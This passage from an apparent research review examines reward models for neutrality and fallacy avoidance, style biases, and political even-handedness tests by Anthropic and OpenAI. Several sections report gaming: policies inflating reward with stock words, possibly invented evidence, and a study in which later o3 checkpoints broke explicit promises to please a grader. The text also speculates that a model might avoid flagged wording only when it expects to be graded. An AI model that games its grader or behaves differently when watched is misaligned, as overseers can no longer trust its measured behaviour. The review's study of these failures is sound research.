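The helpfulness reward depends heavily on specific evidence. An answer that does the task without dates, statistics, court cases or quotations gets −0.5, and adding them can raise the reward to 1. The judge has to check whether such evidence is present, but its instructions don't require it to verify the evidence and include no sources.

Gemini might recognize some false claims from its training data, but it is less likely to catch an invented statistic about a little-known policy. A 14-billion-parameter model also has limited knowledge of real statistics to use instead. The evaluation gives credit for specific evidence in the same way, and Phan and colleagues did not test factual accuracy. The rise in helpfulness to 95.1% could therefore partly reflect invented evidence, though nothing in the study shows that it does.

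In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) trained Google's PaLM 2 to give neutral answers on controversial topics. Their published sample answers show the risk. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote that the US tax agency classified cryptocurrency as property in 2022, when the agency actually did so in 2014. A version trained only to imitate good examples gave no dates or figures in its corresponding answer, so it did not make this mistake.

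One wrong date can't show that the reward caused more errors. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model states false information, as other language models do, and that their small training set is unlikely to fix this. They measured how many answers contained supporting details but not how many of those details were correct.

### Neutral answers from 300 examples

Hoffmann and colleagues' training data consisted of 300 questions and answers on topics such as the drinking age and the death penalty. Four people from different backgrounds wrote them, criticizing and revising each other's drafts. They also wrote deliberately slanted answers so that the data would include bad examples. Three to five people then rated each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5.

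Raters agreed with the final verdict of "neutral" or "not neutral" about 91% of the time, which is high for such a subjective task. But many cases were easy, since nearly three quarters of the answers had an average score of 1 or below, or 4 or above.

The rating scale discouraged evasion. An answer needed an average rating of 3 to count as neutral, and the guidelines placed answers that were "neutral but not informative" below that. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a reward model on these ratings, so their neutrality reward also favored informative and clearly written answers.

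The experiments tested several training methods on 1,190 new questions. The table gives results for topics that appeared in the training data, all from models prompted to be neutral.

| Method | Neutral | With supporting details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 80.6% | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.6% | 44.4% | 27.3% |
| Best of ten answers, chosen by the reward model | 87.1% | 69.8% | 15.8% |
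| Imitation of the 132 best examples | 96.9% | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 84.9% | 8.3% |

Most of the gain in neutrality came from imitation. Adding reinforcement learning raised neutrality by only two percentage points, or about 19 of the 890 answers in this part of the test, but it greatly increased supporting details and reduced oversimplification. The results were about as good on 30 topics not in the training data, so the model had not just memorized arguments.

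People rated the training examples, but Gemini 1.5 rated the trained models' answers. Gemini had agreed with the human verdict on 95% of the 300 examples. Its 5% error rate is larger than the two-point gain in neutrality, so that gain may not be real. The gain in supporting details is too large to dismiss this way. The only people who checked the trained models' answers were the researchers, who compared answers to five randomly chosen questions.

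In one of those questions, a user endorsed factory farming and asked for arguments in its favor. PaLM 2 with only a prompt gave four arguments for it. The fully trained model gave two for and two against, then called the decision "a complex one". It ended with the same phrase when another user asked for arguments against online anonymity.

Hoffmann and colleagues want two-sided answers because they want people to understand views they don't hold. Phan and colleagues would count a two-sided answer as a failure when the user asked for one side. Their training judge gives such an answer a score of 1 or 2, which means a reward of −2 or −1. A student preparing one side of a debate would probably agree with that score, but someone who has only ever heard one side might learn more from the two-sided answer.

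A model that always presents two sides could also create false balance. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out topics on which scientists agree, but they also departed from Wikipedia's policy by giving widespread moral views equal weight with peer-reviewed studies. In one answer, about alternative medicine, the trained model did not treat every claim as equal and wrote that scientific evidence was lacking for many conditions. But the test did not cover questions on which the evidence clearly favors one side.

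### What each reward added

Each of the four experiments rewarded something besides neutrality or penalized changes from the original model. The table compares these additions and how far human readers confirmed the results.

| Experiment | Added to neutrality | Result on the study's own measure | Human readers' view of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Penalty for moving away from GPT-2's usual text | Bias fell from 1.313 to 0.339 | Slightly less biased |
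| Madanagopal and Caverlee | Meaning and fluency | Neutrality rose from 52.5 to 66.5 | Slightly less biased |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Information and clear writing, through the ratings | Neutral answers rose from 80.6% to 99.0% | Only the researchers compared answers |
| Phan and colleagues | Evidence, a verdict and doing what the user asked | Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% | Not reported |

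The added rewards probably explain why the models remained useful, but there is less evidence that they made the models neutral. Only Madanagopal and Caverlee compared training with and without these rewards, and neutrality hardly changed. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement in neutrality came from good examples. Phan and colleagues changed the prompts, the anchors and both rewards at once, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

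The evidence that neutrality scores teach evasion is also less direct than the arithmetic implies. The clearest measured case is the loss of meaning when Madanagopal and Caverlee rewarded neutrality alone. Ziegenbein and colleagues saw a similar result when they rewarded only appropriateness. Both experiments involved rewriting an existing text. A useful test for open political questions would be to retrain Qwen3-14B with the balance score alone and count how often it avoids a verdict.

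A developer could add a factual check as a third factor in the formula that Phan and colleagues use. If an answer with an invented statistic scored 0 on that check, its reward would fall from 12 to 0, however balanced and detailed it was. The judge would need access to reliable sources, and a good answer that it wrongly marked as false would lose its entire reward.

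## How models satisfy rewards through style

Few researchers have trained models on fallacy or neutrality scores, but many have studied other rewards that a model can raise by changing its style. Models trained on such rewards usually improve at first, but they also pick up the lists, stock phrases and tone that increase the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues call such traits "survivor features", meaning those that remain when a reward model reduces many human preferences to one number.

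### When a higher score stops meaning better text

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimized for a higher score. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those choices, and then optimized policies against the proxies.

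The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, and the starting model's score is zero. The term α sets how fast quality improves as the policy moves away from its starting point, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull quality back down.

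Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 (invented values). The gold score peaks at about 1.8, when d is about 4.5, and returns to zero when d is about 12. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.3, the gold score peaks at about 3.1, when d is about 10. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore let training continue much further before the gold score starts to fall.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. For this method, the formula is d × (α − β × d). They chose it using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that its prediction held at n = 60,000, so it is unlikely to be just a curve fitted to results they already knew.

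Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from the starting model, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Adding a KL penalty affected quality the same way as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They also worked out what purely random errors would do. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any gain in score that is real is

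variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise).

When the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. This kind of noise never lowers true quality, so it can't explain the observed decline. A fallacy detector's false alarms often follow a pattern, so they could make a model's arguments worse rather than only waste part of the training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality. A simple quadratic curve in d fits about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the curve's rise and fall. How the curve depends on the amount of training data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found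 no explicit law for its effect.

A fallacy score would probably produce a similar rise and fall, but the peak could come earlier. The proxies in the 2022 experiment could err only by failing to match the gold model, while a fallacy detector can also learn errors in its labels. A detector may also have too little training data. The proxies barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and the LOGIC collection is only slightly larger. But today's detectors start from much stronger language models and may need fewer examples.

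### Lists, bold text and length

A reward model can learn a preference for a style from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on preference pairs from which they had removed all lists, and another on pairs without bold text. They then added a few pairs in which both answers had the same text but only the preferred one had the format. For each format, they measured the effect on 200 test pairs that differed only in formatting, so an unbiased model would choose the formatted version half the time.

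| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removals, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs.

When Zhang and colleagues used four of their reward models to train Llama-3-8B with DPO, the preference for formatting carried over, and all four resulting policies used more lists and bold text than the original model. This included the policy trained with the reward model that had seen no biased pairs, so removing those pairs did not prevent the increase. The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring new answers as the policy changed. With this method, 20,000 pairs produced about as much formatting as 60,000 pairs did with a single round of DPO.

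Fallacy datasets can link style to labels much more strongly. In Mouchel and colleagues' training pairs, the source of a text always matched its label. Calm wording could become a shortcut in the same way if most of the sound arguments are calm.

The experiment is easier to interpret than a similar one on fallacies would be, because removing bold text leaves the words unchanged. Rewording an argument can also change its claim, as when "poisoning children" becomes "affecting water quality". A developer could still adapt the test by writing calm and heated versions of each sound argument, with the same facts in both, and checking how often the detector's result changes.

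Length is the most familiar style bias. In comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. For GPT-4's choices on a different set of questions, the averages were 325 and 239. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so bias doesn't explain all of the difference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model but did not prevent quality from falling, and may have made the fall worse. A fallacy score could push length either way, since counting fallacies favors short texts, while dividing that count by length rewards padding.

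### Rewarding the word "absolutely"

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, one of which wrote out its reasoning before answering. They scored answers with an ordinary reward model but added an obvious loophole, a bonus of half a standard deviation for any answer containing the word "absolutely". The table gives the share of answers that contained the word.

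| Training step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both models ended up using the word almost every time. The reasoning model reached that rate about 30 steps sooner, even though it started out using the word less often. There is only one reported run of each kind, so the difference in speed is less certain than the outcome.

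A penalty on wording could work faster than this bonus. Each prompt produced eight answers, and if 1% of answers contain a word, only about 8% of such groups include it, so training had few chances to apply the bonus. If half of a model's answers on a subject contained loaded wording, about 99% of groups would include answers both with and without it, and GRPO could start penalizing it immediately. The incentive would also be similar in size. In the earlier river example, one flag lowers the reward by 0.1, or about 0.8 standard deviations within that group of answers.

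However, "absolutely" is easy to add without changing anything else, and the bonus was deliberately designed not to depend on quality. A fallacy detector sometimes penalizes real errors, so training on its scores would remove some wording that should be removed.

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits that grew during ordinary training, which gave no bonus for using any particular word. They compared each model's answers to two sets of user requests before and after reinforcement learning.

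| Change during training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers ending with an offer that invites another message | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Answers that praise themselves, such as "a comprehensive response" | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

All four habits increased in both models, but in the reasoning model the increase came less from bullet points and more from self-praise and closing offers. A developer who checked only formatting would have concluded that the reasoning model exploited the reward less.

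The training also had benefits. In a blind human comparison on 50 prompts, the reasoning model's answers beat those of Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost nine times as large, 60% of the time. But its score on a test of following simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, fell from 56.0 to 36.4. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which has difficulty detecting whether an answer has followed such instructions. A fallacy score has similar gaps because it doesn't reward answering the question or getting the facts right. Without other rewards, those abilities could decline while the score improved.

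### Style and error inside a reward model

If a reward model stored its preference for polished writing separately from its other mistakes, a developer could remove that preference without changing the rest. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They first compiled 1,203 pairs of answers, with one good answer and one with a planted flaw in each pair. In the professional pairs, mostly about law and policy, the flawed answers had almost the same length and structure as the good ones.

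Eight public reward models gave the good answer the higher score in 68% to 84% of test pairs. They did much worse on some kinds of flaw. When the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, and the best of the eight did so 77% of the time. Training a policy on such a reward model would make it sound more certain than the evidence allows. A label for unqualified assertion might counteract this, so a list of rhetorical faults could correct some of an ordinary reward model's biases, though it would also add its own.

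These reward models score an answer by multiplying its internal representation, a long list of numbers, by a fixed set of weights. The repair method, HARVE, targets the kinds of flaw on which each model had done worst. Liu, Bo and colleagues took cases the model had judged wrongly and calculated the average difference between the representations of the flawed and good answers. They then removed the part of the weights that responded to this difference.

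To see how much of the problem was style, they split each difference into a part shared with general style and the rest. The figures below are average changes in how often the eight reward models preferred the good answer, counting only the kinds of flaw the repair targeted.

| Part removed | Change |
|---|---|
| Style only | −0.8 points |
| Everything except style | +5.3 points |
| Both together | +16.7 points |

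Removing style alone did not help, but removing both parts helped far more than their separate effects would suggest. The reward models' errors evidently depended on style and other features together. "Style" here meant the difference between the longest and shortest good answers. That difference included elaboration and vocabulary, but it may have missed the contrast between calm and heated wording, which matters most for a fallacy score.

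At its best settings, HARVE improved accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21.1 points, compared with 7.4 for the better of two methods that retrained the reward model. HARVE requires access to the reward model's weights, so it can't repair a commercial LLM judge. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train any policy on the repaired reward models. A policy could still learn to exploit flaws that their 1,203 pairs don't cover.

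### Penalties that fall on dialects and groups

Toxicity classifiers, which score how abusive or offensive a text is, are the closest large precedent for penalizing wording. The main warnings about them date from 2021 and concern models that are now very old. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that simple methods greatly improved automatic toxicity scores but made models worse at handling texts about marginalized groups or in their dialects. After strong interventions, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as toxic.

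Albert Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Their detoxified models did worse on African American English and on prompts that mentioned minority identities. The researchers traced this to accidental patterns in the training data. A dialect or the name of a group often appeared in texts labelled toxic, so the methods penalized those words along with the abuse.

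Fallacy and bias labels could have the same effect through subject matter. If most training examples about poisoned children or police violence are labeled "emotional appeal", a detector may penalize the subject itself. The penalty would then most affect the people with the most reason to write about such harms. The comparison is weaker for labels such as circular reasoning, which have no obvious connection to a group or subject.

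More recent evidence shows how bias can pass from preference labels through a reward model into a policy. Gaebler and colleagues used a task in which a model recommends one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They changed the person's name and pronouns but kept all other details the same. They then altered a growing share of the preference labels to favor the stereotypical job and trained reward models on the resulting labels.

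Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often as the labels became more biased. The bias also appeared in their film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Recommendations changed little when the reward was built from a list of written criteria. The list had an item for treating similar people differently, but no item could express which gender should get which job, so the reward could hardly learn the stereotype.

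This result supports using an explicit list rather than a reward model trained directly on people's overall preferences. But the protection depends on what the list leaves out. A list that includes "emotional appeal" can easily be biased against emotional subjects, because that item is itself a biased judgement.

### Learning what the grader wants

A policy can pick up a habit such as saying "absolutely" without representing the grader. More capable models may also learn to adjust their behavior to what they expect a grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

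They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
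|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Other effects of the documents can't easily explain this growth, because they would influence both copies. For example, the documents mention honesty repeatedly, which may be why both copies broke the promise much less often at the early stage than before reading them.

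Tests of coding style resemble a fallacy score more closely. Højmark and colleagues gave the copies conflicting documents about harmless preferences, such as whether the grader or the users liked double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions generally followed the grader's preferences more, though the trend varied by test. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, behavior changed comparatively little during training. The versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to any stated preference.

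Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards through outright cheating strengthened the tendency. The version that other researchers had trained this way shifted an average of 86 points toward the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the original.

These results matter more for a frontier developer than for anyone repeating the small fallacy experiments, because o3 is far more capable than the models in those experiments and went through much longer reinforcement learning. If a bias score became one reward among many in such a run, the model might avoid flagged wording when a text seemed likely to be graded and use it elsewhere. The measured fallacy rate would then exaggerate the improvement. Nobody has tested this for fallacy scores, and the o3 results may not carry over, because keeping a promise is quite different from choosing a word.

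### When rewarding structure improved the writing

Rewards for how a text is written can also work well. In *Align to Structure*, Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to write long essays, many of them arguing for or against a claim from an online debating forum. They tried two rewards separately. The first was a larger language model's score for how logically the essay progressed, how well it was organized and whether it emphasized its points suitably. The second was based on a classifier's prediction of whether a person or a machine had written the essay, which depended partly on how its clauses related to each other, for example as cause or contrast.

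GPT-4o compared essays on 1,000 new prompts and generally preferred those from the models trained on either reward to those from the original model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model trained on the first reward used more section headings, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo strongly prefers several kinds of formatting.

A second test is more convincing because it did not use a language model as judge. The trained models summarized 5,000 long reports from the US Government Accountability Office, a task they had not been trained on. Kim and colleagues scored the summaries by their word overlap with expert-written ones. The score rose from 53.2 for the original model to 55.5 with the first reward and 55.9 with the second. Training on a general reward model for human preferences left it at 53.3.

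The first reward worked even though its scores matched human essay grades only moderately, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.47, so a fallacy detector might help despite being far from perfect. Both rewards also gave credit for things a good essay contains and penalized essays shorter than requested, so a model could not score well by writing less.

The model trained on the first reward used more words such as "therefore" and "moreover", and added headings such as "Claim 1". These make an argument easier to follow but don't make its reasoning sound. The experiment supports rewarding clarity more than it supports penalizing fallacies, and no human readers checked whether the essays' arguments were better.

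### What has reduced the problem

The simplest remedy is a better reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their reasoning model with three different reward models and changed nothing else. On a test of realistic user requests, scored from −100 to 100, the model's score ranged from −5.9 with the weakest reward model to 40.9 with the strongest. A stronger fallacy detector would help with mistaken labels, but not when an argument fits the label and is still sound.

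A developer who knows which style feature a reward model overvalues can target it directly. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one meant to capture a chosen feature, such as the number of list items. Training penalized any correlation between that feature and the quality output. The reward model's preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54.0%, close to the unbiased 50%, while its accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 85.1% to 89.4%. Deleting every training pair that contained lists or bold text also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy on difficult conversations from 71.4% to 64.4%.

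The same design could stop a fallacy detector from using emotional words as a shortcut, since software can count those words. The developer would have to decide how much of the correlation between emotional words and fallacies is accidental. If writers in the training data who use emotional language really do reason worse, the method would discard some valid evidence along with the bias.

Some faults show up only when a judge compares two answers. Gaebler and colleagues measured flattery by asking a model to rate the same text after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. A larger penalty for changing the rating made all three of their models less sensitive to the user's opinion. The effect extended to arguments, although training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. A similar check could detect political slant by changing which party a story is about and keeping the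 other facts the same. It would take more computation than scoring a single text, because the model has to answer each prompt more than once.

Another approach is to look for answers that have become unusual. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to keep only the information it needs to predict human preferences. In its internal representation, answers that exploited the reward lay far from the answers the policy had given before reinforcement learning. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets. Miao and colleagues penalize answers for that distance and use the share of outliers as a warning to stop training.

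This might catch a policy that repeats a strange phrase to avoid flags, but it is less likely to catch one that avoids them with vague but ordinary prose, such as the remark about "concerns" in the river example.

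## What released models trained for even-handedness show

Anthropic has rewarded its Claude models for political even-handedness since early 2024, and the models do well on the company's own test. A recent Claude model did much worse on a stricter test by outside researchers. Neither result shows what effect the reward had, because outsiders can measure what a finished model writes but not why, and developers, who know which rewards they used, publish little about the effect of each one.

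### The traits that Anthropic rewards

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes character training, a method the company first used on Claude 3. Researchers list the traits they want the model to have. Claude then generates messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values, is shown the traits, and writes several answers to each message. It ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits, and Anthropic uses the rankings to train a preference model, a kind of reward model.

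Several of the traits for Claude that Anthropic published in 2025 concern politics. They include not generating "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views", trying to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", and respecting traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints.

Because Claude ranks whole answers, this method avoids some problems of a summed fallacy score, such as penalizing one harsh phrase under several labels. But a word like "unduly" leaves much to the ranker's judgement, and the ranker is the same model that the training will change. If Claude's idea of balance is slanted, the rankings will be too. Human researchers provide some protection by closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior.

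The trait of not being politically identifiable could also count against accurate answers when the evidence favors one party's position, just as rewarding the political midpoint could. Other traits favor accurate answers, including a willingness to disagree with views that are "factually mistaken". Anthropic hasn't published how Claude ranks answers when two traits conflict.

In 2024, Anthropic rejected three simpler approaches to political questions. Adopting each user's views would be insincere. Training the model to hold "middle" views would still give it a single political outlook, though a less extreme one. Training it to say it has no opinions would make it seem more objective than it is, because models pick up leanings throughout training. The later traits don't quite contradict that last objection, since a model can decline to share an opinion without denying that it has one. Still,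 rewarding a model for hiding its politics makes any remaining lean harder for readers to notice.

### High scores on one test and low scores on another

In November 2025, Anthropic published results for six models on its 1,350 pairs of opposing political requests. Some models received a system prompt, a set of instructions the developer places before every conversation.

| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness |
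|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Claude's high scores did not come from refusing to answer. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, compared with 9% for Llama 4. Both Claude models acknowledged opposing views in less than half of their responses (46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5).

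The comparison between companies is less reliable. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, but GPT-5 and Gemini didn't have one. The test mostly covers US politics, uses one short request at a time and gives every topic equal weight, regardless of how much voters care about it. Anthropic warns that other measures of political bias could give quite different results.

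Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It attributes Claude's approach to politics to character training, reinforced by the system prompt, but doesn't specify how much each contributes. None of Anthropic's posts on the subject gives a score for a version of Claude trained without the political traits.

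Phan and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 themselves, both on Anthropic's requests and on their own paired topics.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.7 | Who ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's requests | Anthropic | 95% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's requests | Phan and colleagues | 90% |
| Helpfulness consistency | Phan and colleagues | 64.3% |
| Sentiment consistency | Phan and colleagues | 39.3% |

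The gap between 95% and 90% is small and could come from a different grader, a different system prompt or chance. The gap between 90% and 39.3% is mostly because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's grader assesses whether two responses are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. The sentiment judge checks for any of 38 rhetorical techniques used on one side only, and two essays of equal length and quality can still differ in how often they hedge.

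The score may also be low partly because the paired topics are not always equivalent. Phan and colleagues match meditation with prayer, Karl Marx with Adam Smith, and Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. One of their templates asks for evidence that the topic is good. If researchers have studied meditation more than prayer, accurate answers will be uneven. A perfectly fair writer might therefore score well below 100%, although unequal pairs can't explain why some models do much better than others on the same pairs.

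Scores also vary within one company's products. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test in 2025, while Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues used the same requests in 2026, though the setups differed. On both of Phan and colleagues' own measures, Grok 4.1 Fast scored well above Grok 4.3. A high score for one version does not reliably predict a high score for the next.

### Adding an even-handedness prompt

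On its website, Anthropic gives Claude a system prompt that includes instructions on political even-handedness. Developers who use the model through its programming interface don't get this prompt. Phan and colleagues ran their test on Opus 4.7 with and without it.

| Setup | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
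| With the prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The prompt increased the consistency of Claude's rhetoric by nearly as much as it reduced the helpfulness of its answers. The helpfulness judge rates each answer as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. If those ratings count as 0, 0.5 and 1, the 11.9-point drop in helpfulness is equivalent to about 24 in every 100 answers falling by one level. Most of the change was from helpful to partially helpful, so Claude was mainly giving weaker answers rather than refusing.

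Whether the answers were really worse depends on what the user wanted. The test uses requests for one side of an issue, such as "Argue that socialism is bad", and the judge marks an answer down for hedges, caveats and unrequested counterarguments. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, but also to lean toward balanced information on political questions, so Anthropic might consider some of those caveats improvements.

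This experiment tested the effect of a prompt. Both versions of Claude had the same weights and character training, so the difference between them can't show what character training did. It also doesn't show that rewarding even-handedness must reduce helpfulness, since Political Consistency Training raised both scores in a smaller model. It does show that a developer who tracked only sentiment consistency would have counted the prompt as a clear improvement.

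Prompts can also change how readers see a model. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Hall suggests that companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models accordingly. Greater trust doesn't show whether the answers lost useful content, as happened in the Claude test.

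### OpenAI's five kinds of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an automated test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation** dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
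- **User escalation** mirrors and amplifies the political stance in the question.
- **Personal political expression** presents a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage** emphasizes one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one.
- **Political refusal** declines to engage without a valid reason.

The escalation category covers emotionally charged language, but it is narrower than the "emotional appeal" label on a fallacy list because the grader compares the answer with the question. If a user asks, "Why did those monsters keep poisoning our children?", an answer that also calls the company's owners monsters would count as escalation. A calm report of what the company's documents prove should not, although a grader without the documents might classify it as echoing the user's accusation.

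The refusal category gives the score some protection against evasion. But a reply that the water supply is "a complex issue with many perspectives" isn't exactly a refusal, and it doesn't insult the user, escalate, state an opinion or favor a side. It could do well in all five categories unless the grader treated it as declining to engage.

The grader lists the problems in each category and then gives a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a model trained to reach zero would have to write differently from them.

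Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may adopt liberal framing more readily, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative, since it is hard to match the emotional force of two political questions.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That percentage is out of all responses, including those about recipes and software. If, hypothetically, 1% of all responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased under the same estimate.

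OpenAI doesn't say that it uses this score as a training reward. It says it set out to build a realistic evaluation "in order to test and train our models", and that separate categories help it pursue "targeted behavioral fixes". Those phrases could describe using the score as a reward, or using it to find weaknesses and correcting them with better examples. GPT-5 also differs from o3 and GPT-4o in many ways, so we can't tell from its lower bias score which method OpenAI used.

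### Fewer rules about style

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address".

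OpenAI's update to its Model Spec removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and style should now adapt to people's preferences. But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the spec keeps a strong default of approaching questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because they seem to want it.

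This change is weak evidence against using long lists of rhetorical faults, because OpenAI attributed it to the growing abilities of its models, not to any failure of training on style rules. The Spec also describes what OpenAI is aiming for, which its models have not fully achieved. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new methods to teach the values.

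Outside commentators disagree about how much has changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions line by line and finds the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He also objects that some of the retired guidance, such as sections on loving humanity and being curious, was about more than style. Adapting style to people's preferences is also risky, because rewards based on what people like have taught models to add lists, self-praise and closing offers.

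### Looking inside a model that writes neutral text

A model can write neutral text while still representing partisanship internally. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examines this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Tam compared the base model, which had only learned to continue text, with the Instruct version, which Meta had also trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. For that later training, Meta used imitation of good answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), without reinforcement learning.

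To find partisan structure, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Tam trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the author's party from the Instruct model's hidden states. At layer 18 of 32, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time.

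The probe's weights define a direction, *ω*, in the space of possible hidden states. Any text then gets a partisan score:

partisan score = *h* · *ω*,

where *h* is the text's hidden state. Positive scores resemble Republican tweets and negative scores resemble Democratic ones.

Tam then gave both models 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters. The base model's continuations were often partisan. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The Instruct model wrote that abortion was "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on each side. Its partisan scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, compared with −0.50 to 1.25 for the base model.

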